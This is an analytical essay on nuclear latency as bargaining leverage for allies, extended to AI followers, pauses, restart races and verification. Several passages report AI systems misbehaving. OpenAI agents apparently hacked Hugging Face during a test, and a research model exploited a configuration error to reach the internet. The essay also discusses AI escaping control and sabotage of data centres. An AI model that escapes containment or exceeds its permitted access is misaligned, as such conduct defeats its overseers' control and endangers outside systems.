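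Some presidents have been less worried. Volpe writes that Eisenhower thought West Germany's potential to build a bomb helped to restrain the Soviet Union. Chevreuil (2026) recalls that Donald Trump, as a candidate in 2016, described Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons as inevitable and potentially good for the United States. A president who believes this has little reason to offer an ally commitments in return for not building nuclear weapons, so the ally's threat to build them is much less effective.

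Eisenhower's view of West Germany shows how latency can influence an enemy and a protector at the same time. If an ally uses its latency to win more American troops, its enemy faces a stronger alliance. But to pressure its protector, the ally may have to publicly question the protector's promises, and its enemy will hear those doubts too.

Steps that reassure the protector can also make the ally easier to attack. Volpe suggests that a state can make its promise of restraint more believable by keeping its nuclear plants above ground and dependent on foreign suppliers. To deter an enemy, however, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* recommends dispersing and protecting the plants so that they are more likely to survive a strike.

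### Why bargaining power peaks in the middle

In his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe argues that a state needs enough capability to make its threat to arm believable, but not so much that nobody believes its promise to stop. He calls the range between these limits a "sweet spot" and finds that it begins roughly when a state can produce fissile material.

The earlier condition for deterrence can be adapted to show this. Let p be the chance that the ally gets a bomb if its protector refuses its demand, and q the chance that it gets one even if the protector agrees. C is the harm the ally's bomb would do to the protector, and K is the cost of the concession. The protector should agree if

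(p − q) × C > K.

In this example the numbers are invented, with C set to 100 and K to 30.

| The ally's capability | p | q | (p − q) × C | Should the protector agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to make fissile material | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | No |
| Its first enrichment or reprocessing plants | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 | Yes |
| Large plants and a stock of material | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 | No |

A more advanced programme raises q partly because the state has more to give up. To be equally convincing, it would have to dismantle machines, surrender material and admit more inspectors. The programme also gains supporters, since scientists, officials and companies depend on its budget, and leaders may have told voters that it is a source of national pride.

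Even a friendly government may break its promise. Taiwan gave up its pursuit of the bomb under American pressure in the 1970s, but secretly resumed building plants to make fissile material in the late 1980s. Still, an ally may find it easier than an enemy to promise restraint, because a concession such as more troops can make it feel safe enough not to want a bomb. But Volpe notes that a closer nuclear alliance could also make South Koreans fear being dragged into an American war, and so increase their interest in a bomb of their own.

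### Volpe's cases

| Country and period | Capability | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1963–66 | Civil reprocessing under development | Shared control of NATO nuclear forces | A permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but no shared control |
| Japan, 1964–70 | Civil plutonium programme under development | Stronger defence commitments and the return of Okinawa and other islands | Both, after which it joined the NPT |
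| South Korea, 1970s | No way to make fissile material | New American security commitments | No major change to the alliance |
| North Korea, early 1990s | Able to produce plutonium | Energy aid and other concessions | A deal in 1994 that froze its plutonium programme |
| North Korea, 2000s | Large quantities of plutonium | Further concessions | A freeze became steadily more costly and less attractive to the regime |
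| Iran, 2010–15 | Enrichment plants and a growing stock of uranium | Relief from sanctions | The 2015 agreement, after deep cuts to its programme |

The contrast between North Korea's two attempts fits the theory well, because the same government found it harder to make a deal once it had more plutonium. But the United States had also changed presidents and discovered a secret enrichment programme that made North Korea's promises harder to trust.

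Japan's success is harder to attribute to latency. American officials concluded by 1965 that Japan's leaders were unlikely to build a bomb soon, but worried that they might reconsider if the alliance weakened or China became more dangerous. Japanese leaders encouraged this worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open. But the United States had other reasons to return Okinawa, because continued American rule was unpopular in Japan and could have endangered the American bases there.

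The cases also suggest that an ally can start bargaining before it has a working reprocessing plant. West Germany was still developing reprocessing in 1963, and Japan's plant at Tokai did not open until 1977, so Washington was reacting to what both countries would soon be able to do. South Korea also sought a plant but had to buy it abroad, so the United States could press the seller as well as the buyer. The start of the sweet spot may therefore depend on whether the protector can still easily stop the programme, as well as on whether the ally can make fissile material.

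### Does being closer to a bomb weaken an ally's hand?

Fuhrmann expects a state to gain more influence as it gets closer to a bomb, whereas Volpe's curve implies that bargaining power eventually falls. Volpe doubts that a state close to a bomb can still reassure others, while Fuhrmann thinks it can. They differ partly because they study different situations. A state asking its protector for a concession has to promise restraint in return, but a state that hopes to deter an invasion by threatening to build and use a bomb depends less on such a promise.

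Japan's case today supports Fuhrmann's argument. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* says Japan has 45 tons of plutonium, eight of them in Japan, and can also enrich uranium. On capability alone, it should be well past the peak of Volpe's curve, yet few governments expect it to build a bomb, probably because of its long record of inspected civil use. North Korea had no such record in the 2000s, and its case supports Volpe's argument. The peak may therefore come at a higher level of capability for a trusted ally than for an enemy.

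### South Korea and the French reprocessing plant

In the early 1970s South Korea had good reason to worry about its protection. North Korea had tried to assassinate President Park Chung-hee in 1968, and in 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. Park started a small nuclear weapons programme, and his government negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant. Volpe (2017) writes in *Atomic Leverage* that South Korea sought plutonium to prevent further American withdrawals.

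Fuhrmann says the French plant had a strictly civilian purpose but would have made it easier for South Korea to build a bomb. The United States cared less about the plant's stated purpose than about what it could do. In 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, urged Washington to make it "indelibly clear that far more than our nuclear support is at stake". He wrote that if South Korea went ahead, the whole range of security and political relations would suffer, and Congress might cut military aid to the country.

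This threat was awkward for the United States because abandoning South Korea would have given Park a much stronger reason to build a bomb. But South Korea would have lost American protection at once, while a bomb was still years away. The Americans also worked to block South Korea's imports of reprocessing technology, which it needed to make plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

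The United States was now using Park's need for protection to control his nuclear programme, the opposite of what he had wanted. He did not secure a lasting commitment on troops either. In 1977 President Carter announced plans to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea, but he suspended them two years later after new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than expected.

### Secretary Rice's visit to Tokyo

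North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Within days Shoichi Nakagawa, the policy chief of Japan's governing party, said the country should discuss whether to have nuclear weapons. The prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said Japan would keep its policy of not having them. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, arrived in Tokyo on 18 October and assured Japan that the United States had the will and capability to meet the full range of its commitments to defend it. Appearing with her, Japan's foreign minister, Taro Aso, said his country had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons.

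Japan had therefore received a public assurance without issuing a threat. Its government could rule out building a bomb while a senior politician raised the possibility, and it was well known that Japan had the plants to make the material for one. This resembles what Narang calls insurance hedging, in which a state keeps the option of building a bomb in case its protector fails it.

Latency may have made Rice's words more emphatic, but it probably does not explain her visit. She went on to Seoul, where she reassured South Korea, which had no comparable plants. Any American ally within range of North Korea's missiles could have expected some reassurance after the test. During the visit, Rice also only restated an existing promise. Fuhrmann found that restrained latent allies later had more American troops on their soil, which is better evidence that latency can bring material help.

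### South Korea since 2023

In January 2023 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, said his country might need its own nuclear weapons to counter North Korea, but that it would rely on American protection "for now". Three months later he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. In it, the United States agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments regularly discuss nuclear weapons, and also promised to strengthen its forces against North Korea. In return, South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb.

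Panda and Volpe (2024), in *Limited Leverage*, interpret the declaration as a two-way exchange of assurances. Its timing and content support this reading, since each side promised what the other had asked for. But South Korea gained no control over American weapons, and some in Seoul regarded the deal as a consolation prize. Volpe attributes the modest result to South Korea's position just below the sweet spot. It has an advanced nuclear industry and missiles that could carry warheads, but its civil nuclear agreement with the United States has kept it from building large enrichment or reprocessing plants.

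South Korea has since made progress on changing that. In November 2025, after a meeting between Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments published a joint fact sheet. In it, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, consistent with their existing agreement and American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The fact sheet did not itself authorise an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

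Officially, Seoul wants these plants for civil reasons, to make its supply of reactor fuel more secure and to deal with its nuclear waste. The fact sheet also covered a trade settlement that included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, so Washington may have supported the plants more for the money than out of fear of a South Korean bomb. If South Korea gets the plants, however, they will give it more bargaining power. Volpe warned in 2024 that spreading this technology would reduce American influence over allies.

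Public debate in South Korea goes well beyond government policy. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 per cent of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons. Commentary in War on the Rocks describes growing doubts about American commitments after Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called North Korea a "nuclear power". Such opinions can help a government bargain by making its threat to build a bomb more believable, but they are not evidence that it has decided to build one.

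Nuclear sharing, in which an ally takes some part in planning or delivering its protector's weapons, might offer a compromise. Betts (2025), in *The Nuclear Sharing Balancing Act*, expects that a Korean crisis could increase demand for it, which would raise the question of whether the arrangement was strategically serious or only cosmetic. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany a say in nuclear planning, but no veto and no nuclear weapons of its own. South Korea's consultative group is a similar concession, and its value depends largely on how much the United States lets it influence actual plans.

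Saudi Arabia has tried similar bargaining with much less capability. In September 2023, while his government was seeking an American defence pact, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did. Volpe thinks this threat was not credible because Saudi Arabia had no real latency. The Biden administration reportedly still considered supporting a Saudi enrichment programme as part of a wider deal with Israel. Volpe attributes this to Saudi Arabia's influence over oil prices, its arms purchases and its ability to move closer to China or Russia.

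### Germany and Poland

By June 2026, allies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East were openly debating whether American guarantees were still reliable, according to *Defense Dossier*'s editors (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026). Official policy in Germany and Poland has focused on getting more protection from countries that already have nuclear weapons.

Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection in February 2025, shortly before the election that made him chancellor. He later said that such an arrangement should supplement American protection, not replace it. He did not propose a German bomb, which Germany has renounced in the NPT and in the 1990 treaty that allowed its reunification. Some German commentators have discussed a national or European arsenal. Germany has an enrichment plant at Gronau, so it could threaten to arm more credibly than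 most countries, but its government has not openly used that threat in bargaining.

Poland's leaders have been more direct. On 7 March 2025 the prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland must pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, and said he was talking seriously with France about French protection. The president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Vance replied that he would be shocked if Trump supported this. Poland has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, or even a nuclear power station, so by Volpe's theory any threat to build a bomb would give it little leverage.

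France gives both countries another way to bargain with Washington. If Washington values its influence in Europe, it may do more for its allies to keep them from turning to Paris. But it could instead conclude that Europe can manage with less American help. President Macron has since announced a new nuclear doctrine, but an ally that relies on France must still trust a foreign president to risk nuclear war on its behalf.

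### The costs of threatening a protector

A protector can punish an ally without attacking it. The United States supplies nuclear fuel and equipment under strict conditions, and Volpe warns that breaking those conditions could be financially devastating for a country's civil nuclear industry. Sanctions could then hurt the rest of the country's economy. South Korea would be especially exposed because it depends heavily on exports and gets roughly a third of its electricity from nuclear power.

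Even talk of building a bomb can create suspicion. Early in 2025 the US Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries, with which scientific cooperation requires extra checks. Many South Koreans suspected that their debate about nuclear weapons was the reason. But their foreign ministry said it understood that the reason was security at American laboratories, so the listing is weak evidence that the US was punishing South Korea for the debate.

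The worst outcome would be losing the protector altogether. An American president who resents the threat, or no longer minds if the ally arms, may reduce his commitment before the ally has a bomb. The ally would then face its enemy with neither a reliable guarantee nor a weapon. The ally's neighbours might also respond to the threat before the protector did. A South Korean enrichment plant, for example, could strengthen the case in Japan for building a bomb and give North Korea another reason to enlarge its arsenal.

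A government that encourages public support for a nuclear programme to gain leverage may later find the programme hard to give up. Hardliners opposed Iran's negotiators before the 2015 agreement, and Volpe thinks the supreme leader's intervention was instrumental in overcoming them. An elected leader may not have that authority. If South Korean voters came to see enrichment as a right, a president who traded it for American troops could lose the next election to a candidate who promised to restore it.

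## States and AI firms that stay short of the frontier

Many governments face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading systems, called frontier models. A government elsewhere can try to compete with them, rely on them, or keep enough capacity at home to build a substitute if it has to. Since August 2026, two leading companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have each postponed work on new models while keeping everything they need to resume it.

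A single country that stays behind the AI frontier resembles a lone latent nuclear state, because its rivals are already ahead. If all the leaders paused together, each would have to worry that another might restart, as states in a disarmed world would worry that one of them might rearm.

Researchers often apply ideas from nuclear policy to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes studies of stability between rival powers, a "Chips for Peace" plan modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, and proposals to control advanced computer chips much as governments control fissile material. The concept of latency carries over to AI fairly well, since data centres, like enrichment plants, have civil uses.

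### Europe and "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, apply the idea of nuclear latency directly to AI. They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and cite an estimate that a fully independent set of European digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But if Europe just buys American or Chinese AI, its suppliers could cut it off and leave it with nothing to fall back on. They propose "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" system quickly in a crisis. They name Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest example of nuclear latency.

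Under Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan, a group of willing countries would practise on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the models learned in training (the weights) for others to use. A permanent laboratory would adapt these models and train smaller ones to imitate them (distillation). The countries would share computing centres and data, train engineers, and get government departments used to switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what would trigger a build-up, such as sudden export restrictions. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5 for this because, without an agreed trigger, members might still be arguing when they needed to act.

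One of the main problems with a dormant nuclear arsenal is the loss of skills, as happened in the American weapons complex. The plan makes this less likely in Europe because engineers stay in practice by adapting models for everyday use.

Deterrence plays only a small part in the plan. Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would bring "long-term resilience and deterrence", but they don't explain whom it would deter or from what. The obvious candidate is a supplier that might cut off Europe's service to extract a concession. If Europe could replace the service within a few months, the supplier would gain less from cutting it off. This would be deterrence by denial because, like the 1946 plan for matched seizure, it would lower B, the gain from a hostile act, without threatening the supplier with great harm.

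Other writers see less need for a reserve. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in bringing frontier AI into their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends, among other strategies, hedging by using AI from several countries. This protects a government against losing one supplier but, unlike nuclear hedging, doesn't require it to be able to build anything itself.

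### What a follower could keep in reserve

A country would need chips, electricity, staff, model weights and training data to be able to build a frontier model. The nuclear counterparts in this table are rather loose inferences.

| Reserve | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Enrichment machines | They become outdated, and few suppliers make them |
| Data centres and their power supply | Enrichment plants | They are large and easy to find |
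| Trained staff | Weapon designers | They may leave for a richer foreign employer |
| Model weights | Tested warhead designs | They lose value as the frontier advances |
| Training data | Results of past tests | Rivals may have more, or better |

Chips are the easiest of these for a leader to deny. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The United States similarly blocked South Korea's imports of reprocessing technology in the 1970s. A follower that depends on imported chips therefore has to build its reserve before a crisis and then keep replacing it.

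### What a follower could threaten

The follower might threaten to join the race. Europe could tell Washington that if American companies cut it off, it would build its own frontier models. In the earlier condition, (p − q) × C > B, this threat has a low q, because few people expect Europe to reach the frontier if left alone. But C may also be low, because a European model would take customers from American companies and some influence from Washington, whereas a hostile country's model might be a military danger. A hostile country, however, is probably already trying to catch up, so its q is high and a threat to start would be empty.

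A state or firm that stays short of the frontier could also threaten to match whatever the leader gains. This is Schell's argument applied to AI, and it holds only if the leader's early gains are temporary.

A more violent possibility is to disrupt the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical attacks on computing and energy plants. He treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do, not a recommendation.

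A country does not need latency to threaten sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that even Vladimir Putin, who "has little chance of obtaining the technology first", might do so. Russia could attack a data centre with hackers or missiles without having the chips to train a frontier model, whereas a country that had the chips but no means of attack could not make the threat. Latency might make sabotage less likely, because a country that expects to catch up has less reason to stop the leader by force.

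The threat of sabotage also has problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could escalate, and that if projects became resistant to it, only the threat of missiles would remain. Few leaders would believe that a rival would fire missiles at a nuclear-armed country over a computer project, but if a rival did, it could start a nuclear war. The saboteur also has to strike in time, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers will be able to tell when a rival is about to reach superintelligence.

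Some middle powers can threaten to withhold goods and expertise, without building AI or attacking anyone. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* points to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need, and to European, Japanese and South Korean strengths in turning discoveries into products. A government could withhold these immediately, just as Iran could block the Strait of Hormuz without finishing a bomb. But the United States would still have more leverage, and repeated threats would encourage it to make the goods itself.

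Such leverage may also shrink. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, recommends that middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. It warns that the longer they wait to press for limits on American systems, the further ahead the United States will be and the less it will need them. A middle power's AI programme could lose bargaining power if it stops advancing, whereas Volpe thought a nuclear programme could lose it by advancing too far.

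### Would the reserve deter anyone?

The nuclear cases suggest that a reserve deters only if rivals know about it, the path to a finished system is short, the reserve would survive an attack, and its owner shows restraint. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not test their proposal against these conditions, so applying them to AI is an inference.

A rival's AI capability is harder to detect than the first Soviet nuclear test was in 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from it on paper filters. Modern War Institute notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised foreign observers with how little its models cost to develop. A capability cannot deter rivals who don't know about it, but a state or firm behind the frontier can reveal its capability more easily than a nuclear state can, because it can publish a good model without causing an international crisis.

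The length of the path depends on the goal. A latent nuclear state has a fixed target, since a simple bomb is no harder to build today than it was in 1945, but the AI frontier keeps moving. A follower that is nine months behind when it starts a crash programme can catch up only if it moves faster than the leader.

| Follower's speed compared with the leader's | Time to reach today's frontier | Time to catch the leader |
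|---|---|---|
| Half | 18 months | Never |
| Equal | 9 months | Never |
| One and a half times | 6 months | 18 months |
| Double | 4.5 months | 9 months |

A follower that only wants to replace the service it has lost needs what the middle column lists, and can manage with modest resources. One that wants to match the leader needs what the last column lists, and has to move faster than the country with the most chips. The European plan therefore seems practical as insurance, but much less practical as a threat to match anyone.

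Some parts of the reserve are harder to preserve than others. A government can copy model weights to dozens of sites at little cost, which no state can do with a warhead. Large data centres need enormous power supplies, so an enemy can find them, and replacing them could take years. A follower that rents its computing from a foreign company may lose it without an attack, because the company can close the account.

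Visible restraint is an odd condition to apply to Europe, which stays behind the frontier mainly because competing costs too much. Washington has little reason to reward it for doing what it would do anyway. Restraint would matter more for a country that could reach the frontier but chose not to. Such a country would have to persuade its rivals that its data centres were running commercial services and not training a frontier model, even though the same chips can do both.

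### When coming second may be worth little

A few nuclear weapons can deter a country that has thousands, because even one that gets through can destroy a city. An AI system built later may not offset a rival's earlier one in the same way. If the leader's system helps it build a better one, the leader's advantage may grow while the follower is still working on its first system.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to make this comparison. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

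(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of acting. Suppose π is one half and I is 10. If D is 100, the prize must exceed 120. If D is 1,000, it must exceed 1,020. The more terrible the retaliation, the safer both sides are, as long as each can wait without much danger.

The model's next case is a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The model assumes that the winner, if its AI obeys it, will dominate the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate. A catastrophe that harms everyone is still possible, for example if the AI escapes control, but it is just as likely if a country holds back as if it races, because its rival carries on. In the earlier notation, p equals q, so even an enormous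 C cannot deter the country from racing.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why so many analysts ignore manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can achieve. Lalwani says that attacking a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be suicidal.

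AI could weaken that protection. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI might help a country locate its rival's warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons might destroy the systems that command them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes a similar view. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that countries generally take a very long time to modify their strategic defences, so a rival whose science suddenly accelerated might find weaknesses faster than those countries could fix them. It also notes that the United States has developed many defence options that it never deployed, some of which lack the weaknesses of its present forces. These options are a kind of latent capacity, though deploying them would also take time.

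China, Russia, Britain and France can fall behind in AI and still deter an attack as long as their nuclear weapons remain secure, but the deterrence comes from those weapons rather than from their reserve AI capacity. A country that trails in AI and has no nuclear weapons, such as Japan or South Korea, would have to rely on an ally or hope that the AI leader's early gains are modest.

### How quickly followers catch up

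Experts disagree about how long an AI lead lasts. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one group that expects rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly and another that expects catching up to become slower and more expensive.

So far, followers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His estimate deserves some weight because he wants the United States to keep its lead and has no obvious reason to understate it, although a narrow lead does help his case for export controls.

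A gap of six to twelve months is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the first American bomb. But the figure is limited as evidence about deterrence because it compares only public models. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models surpassed every public one in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some might never be released. If the leaders increasingly withhold their best models, the comparison will understate their lead.

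The followers may also depend on the leaders. According to *America First*, nobody has measured how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, a follower can stay close only while the leader keeps releasing its models. An American company that withheld its models would then slow its competitors without slowing its own research. A reserve based on adapting other developers' models would lose value when those models were withheld, which is when its owner would need it most.

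A follower can also stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in ability grows. If some measure of capability doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind faces a leader whose system is twice as capable. If progress speeds up and the measure doubles every four months, the same delay leaves the leader four times ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this continues, past catch-up times will be a poor guide.

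The leader can also try to slow followers down. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing and should mainly avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On present evidence, a well-equipped follower can expect to reproduce the current frontier within about a year. Nobody knows whether it could still do so once the leader has started using AI to speed up its own research.

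### A pause is not disarmament

A company that pauses keeps its weights, chips and staff, so it is closer, in the earlier ranking of nuclear readiness, to a state that takes deployed weapons off alert than to one that dismantles them. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show how quickly such a company can resume.

In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards. It had stopped for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first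 time the company had paused any of its development over safety concerns.

刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold during the pause but continued training and testing on a smaller scale. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

A wider pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier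 training. It released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November, according to Exame.

Anthropic's pause is longer but also partial. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the delay.

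Neither company paused under a treaty or to deter anyone, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a mutual pause would be stable. They are good evidence on restart times. A disarmed nuclear power might need weeks or months to rebuild its weapons, whereas OpenAI had nothing to rebuild after its pauses, which it spent improving its security.

### How a restart race could begin

Schelling expected the fear of finishing last to set off a race to rebuild nuclear weapons, and the same fear could end a pause in AI. A government that suspected its rival of secretly training a new model would have a reason to resume training at once, and the rival would have reason to expect this. The comparison with Schelling is an inference, but worry about rivals is already common. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

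In the earlier formula, a nuclear violator's monopoly lasts d + r − v weeks, where d is the time before others notice, r is their rebuilding time and v is the violator's. After a pause in AI, r and v are both close to zero, so the violator gains roughly d weeks, the time it trained unnoticed. How much this matters depends on who was ahead and how much computing power the violator hid.

Suppose country A is four months ahead of country B when both pause, and one of them then cheats for six months. For simplicity, the table assumes that the cheating country's progress is proportional to the share of its computing power that it devotes to cheating.

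| Who cheats | Share of its computing used | Progress gained | Position when discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 0.6 months | A is 3.4 months ahead |
| B | 50% | 3 months | A is 1 month ahead |
| B | 100% | 6 months | B is 2 months ahead |
| A | 50% | 3 months | A is 7 months ahead |

Small violations matter much less under a pause in AI than under nuclear abolition, because a country gains only about two and a half weeks by hiding a tenth of its computing power. The side that complies still has its models and can resume work on them. A pause is therefore more like Kahn's treaty on large arsenals, which could tolerate some cheating.

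This reassurance no longer holds if a small secret project could achieve a breakthrough with little computing. Recursive self-improvement also makes the assumption of proportional progress less safe, since a few months of secret work might speed up all later work.

A pause in AI is easy to end and resume, unlike the mobilisations of 1914. OpenAI stopped and restarted twice in about two months. Two governments that resumed training because of a false alarm could stop again, but they would not return to exactly the same position, because each would keep whatever its models had learned in the meantime.

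Attacks on data centres would be more dangerous. Suppose both sides have paused, and one destroys most of the other's computing capacity and then resumes training. If the victim needs a year to replace it, r rises from zero to twelve months and the attacker gains a year's lead. With copies of its weights and some working chips, the victim could keep using its existing models, but it could not train much better ones. A nuclear-armed victim might also retaliate, which is a strong reason not to attack.

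### Safeguards for a pause, and their limits

Companies can dispute whether a rival has really paused. 刘 reports that some internet users suspected OpenAI of marketing, or wondered whether other laboratories would use a "safety pause" to explain a training run that was going badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell a real safety pause from either of these, and any state that wants credit for restraint faces the same problem.

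In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to deal with this. Outside experts, from groups such as the testing organisation METR, would work inside each company with access like an employee's and report on whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit them. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company may limit evaluators for fear of revealing its methods to a competitor, much as Iran has kept inspectors out for fear of revealing targets to its enemies.

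Waiting periods would slow the most worrying kind of progress, in which AI models help build their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The delay would give people time to study a model before using it to develop the next one. It would also allow more time to detect violations, as long as rivals observed the same rule.

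According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also favours checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of ability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. Companies would know better than under an open-ended pause what they had to do to continue, and would have less reason to suspect that a competitor had found an excuse to restart. But someone has to judge the evidence, and his latest essay gives no specific thresholds, according to Diario TI.

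International verification is much less advanced. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Governments would then already have a way to verify a pause when they agreed to one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods for verifying a slowdown with and without the other side's cooperation, because a slowdown by one country alone would not work.

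Distributing the computing among more sites would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect, the same conflict between survivability and inspection that Mazarr could not resolve.

A pause would also freeze the ranking of the countries in it, whereas nuclear abolition would leave every state equal, with no weapons. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Threats might persuade China to negotiate, but a country that agrees to a pause only under pressure has a strong motive to cheat.

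### Why companies hold back

A company that stays behind the frontier is usually saving money. It can let a competitor pay for expensive experiments, then adapt an open model or copy the methods that worked. If it also reserves some chips in case it needs to expand, it is hedging in the commercial sense. This doesn't deter competitors, who are unlikely to cancel a product for fear that the company will one day build a better model. At most, being able to switch to its own system may help it get a lower price from its supplier.

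The leading companies' restraint depends partly on what they expect from each other. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One company can defend such a rule by arguing that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company adopted it, none would pause during a close race, when haste is most dangerous.

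By September Amodei had concluded that the industry needed to slow down. Under his plan, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but limits on the pace of progress would depend on coordination among companies and governments. Some of this coordination would require government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

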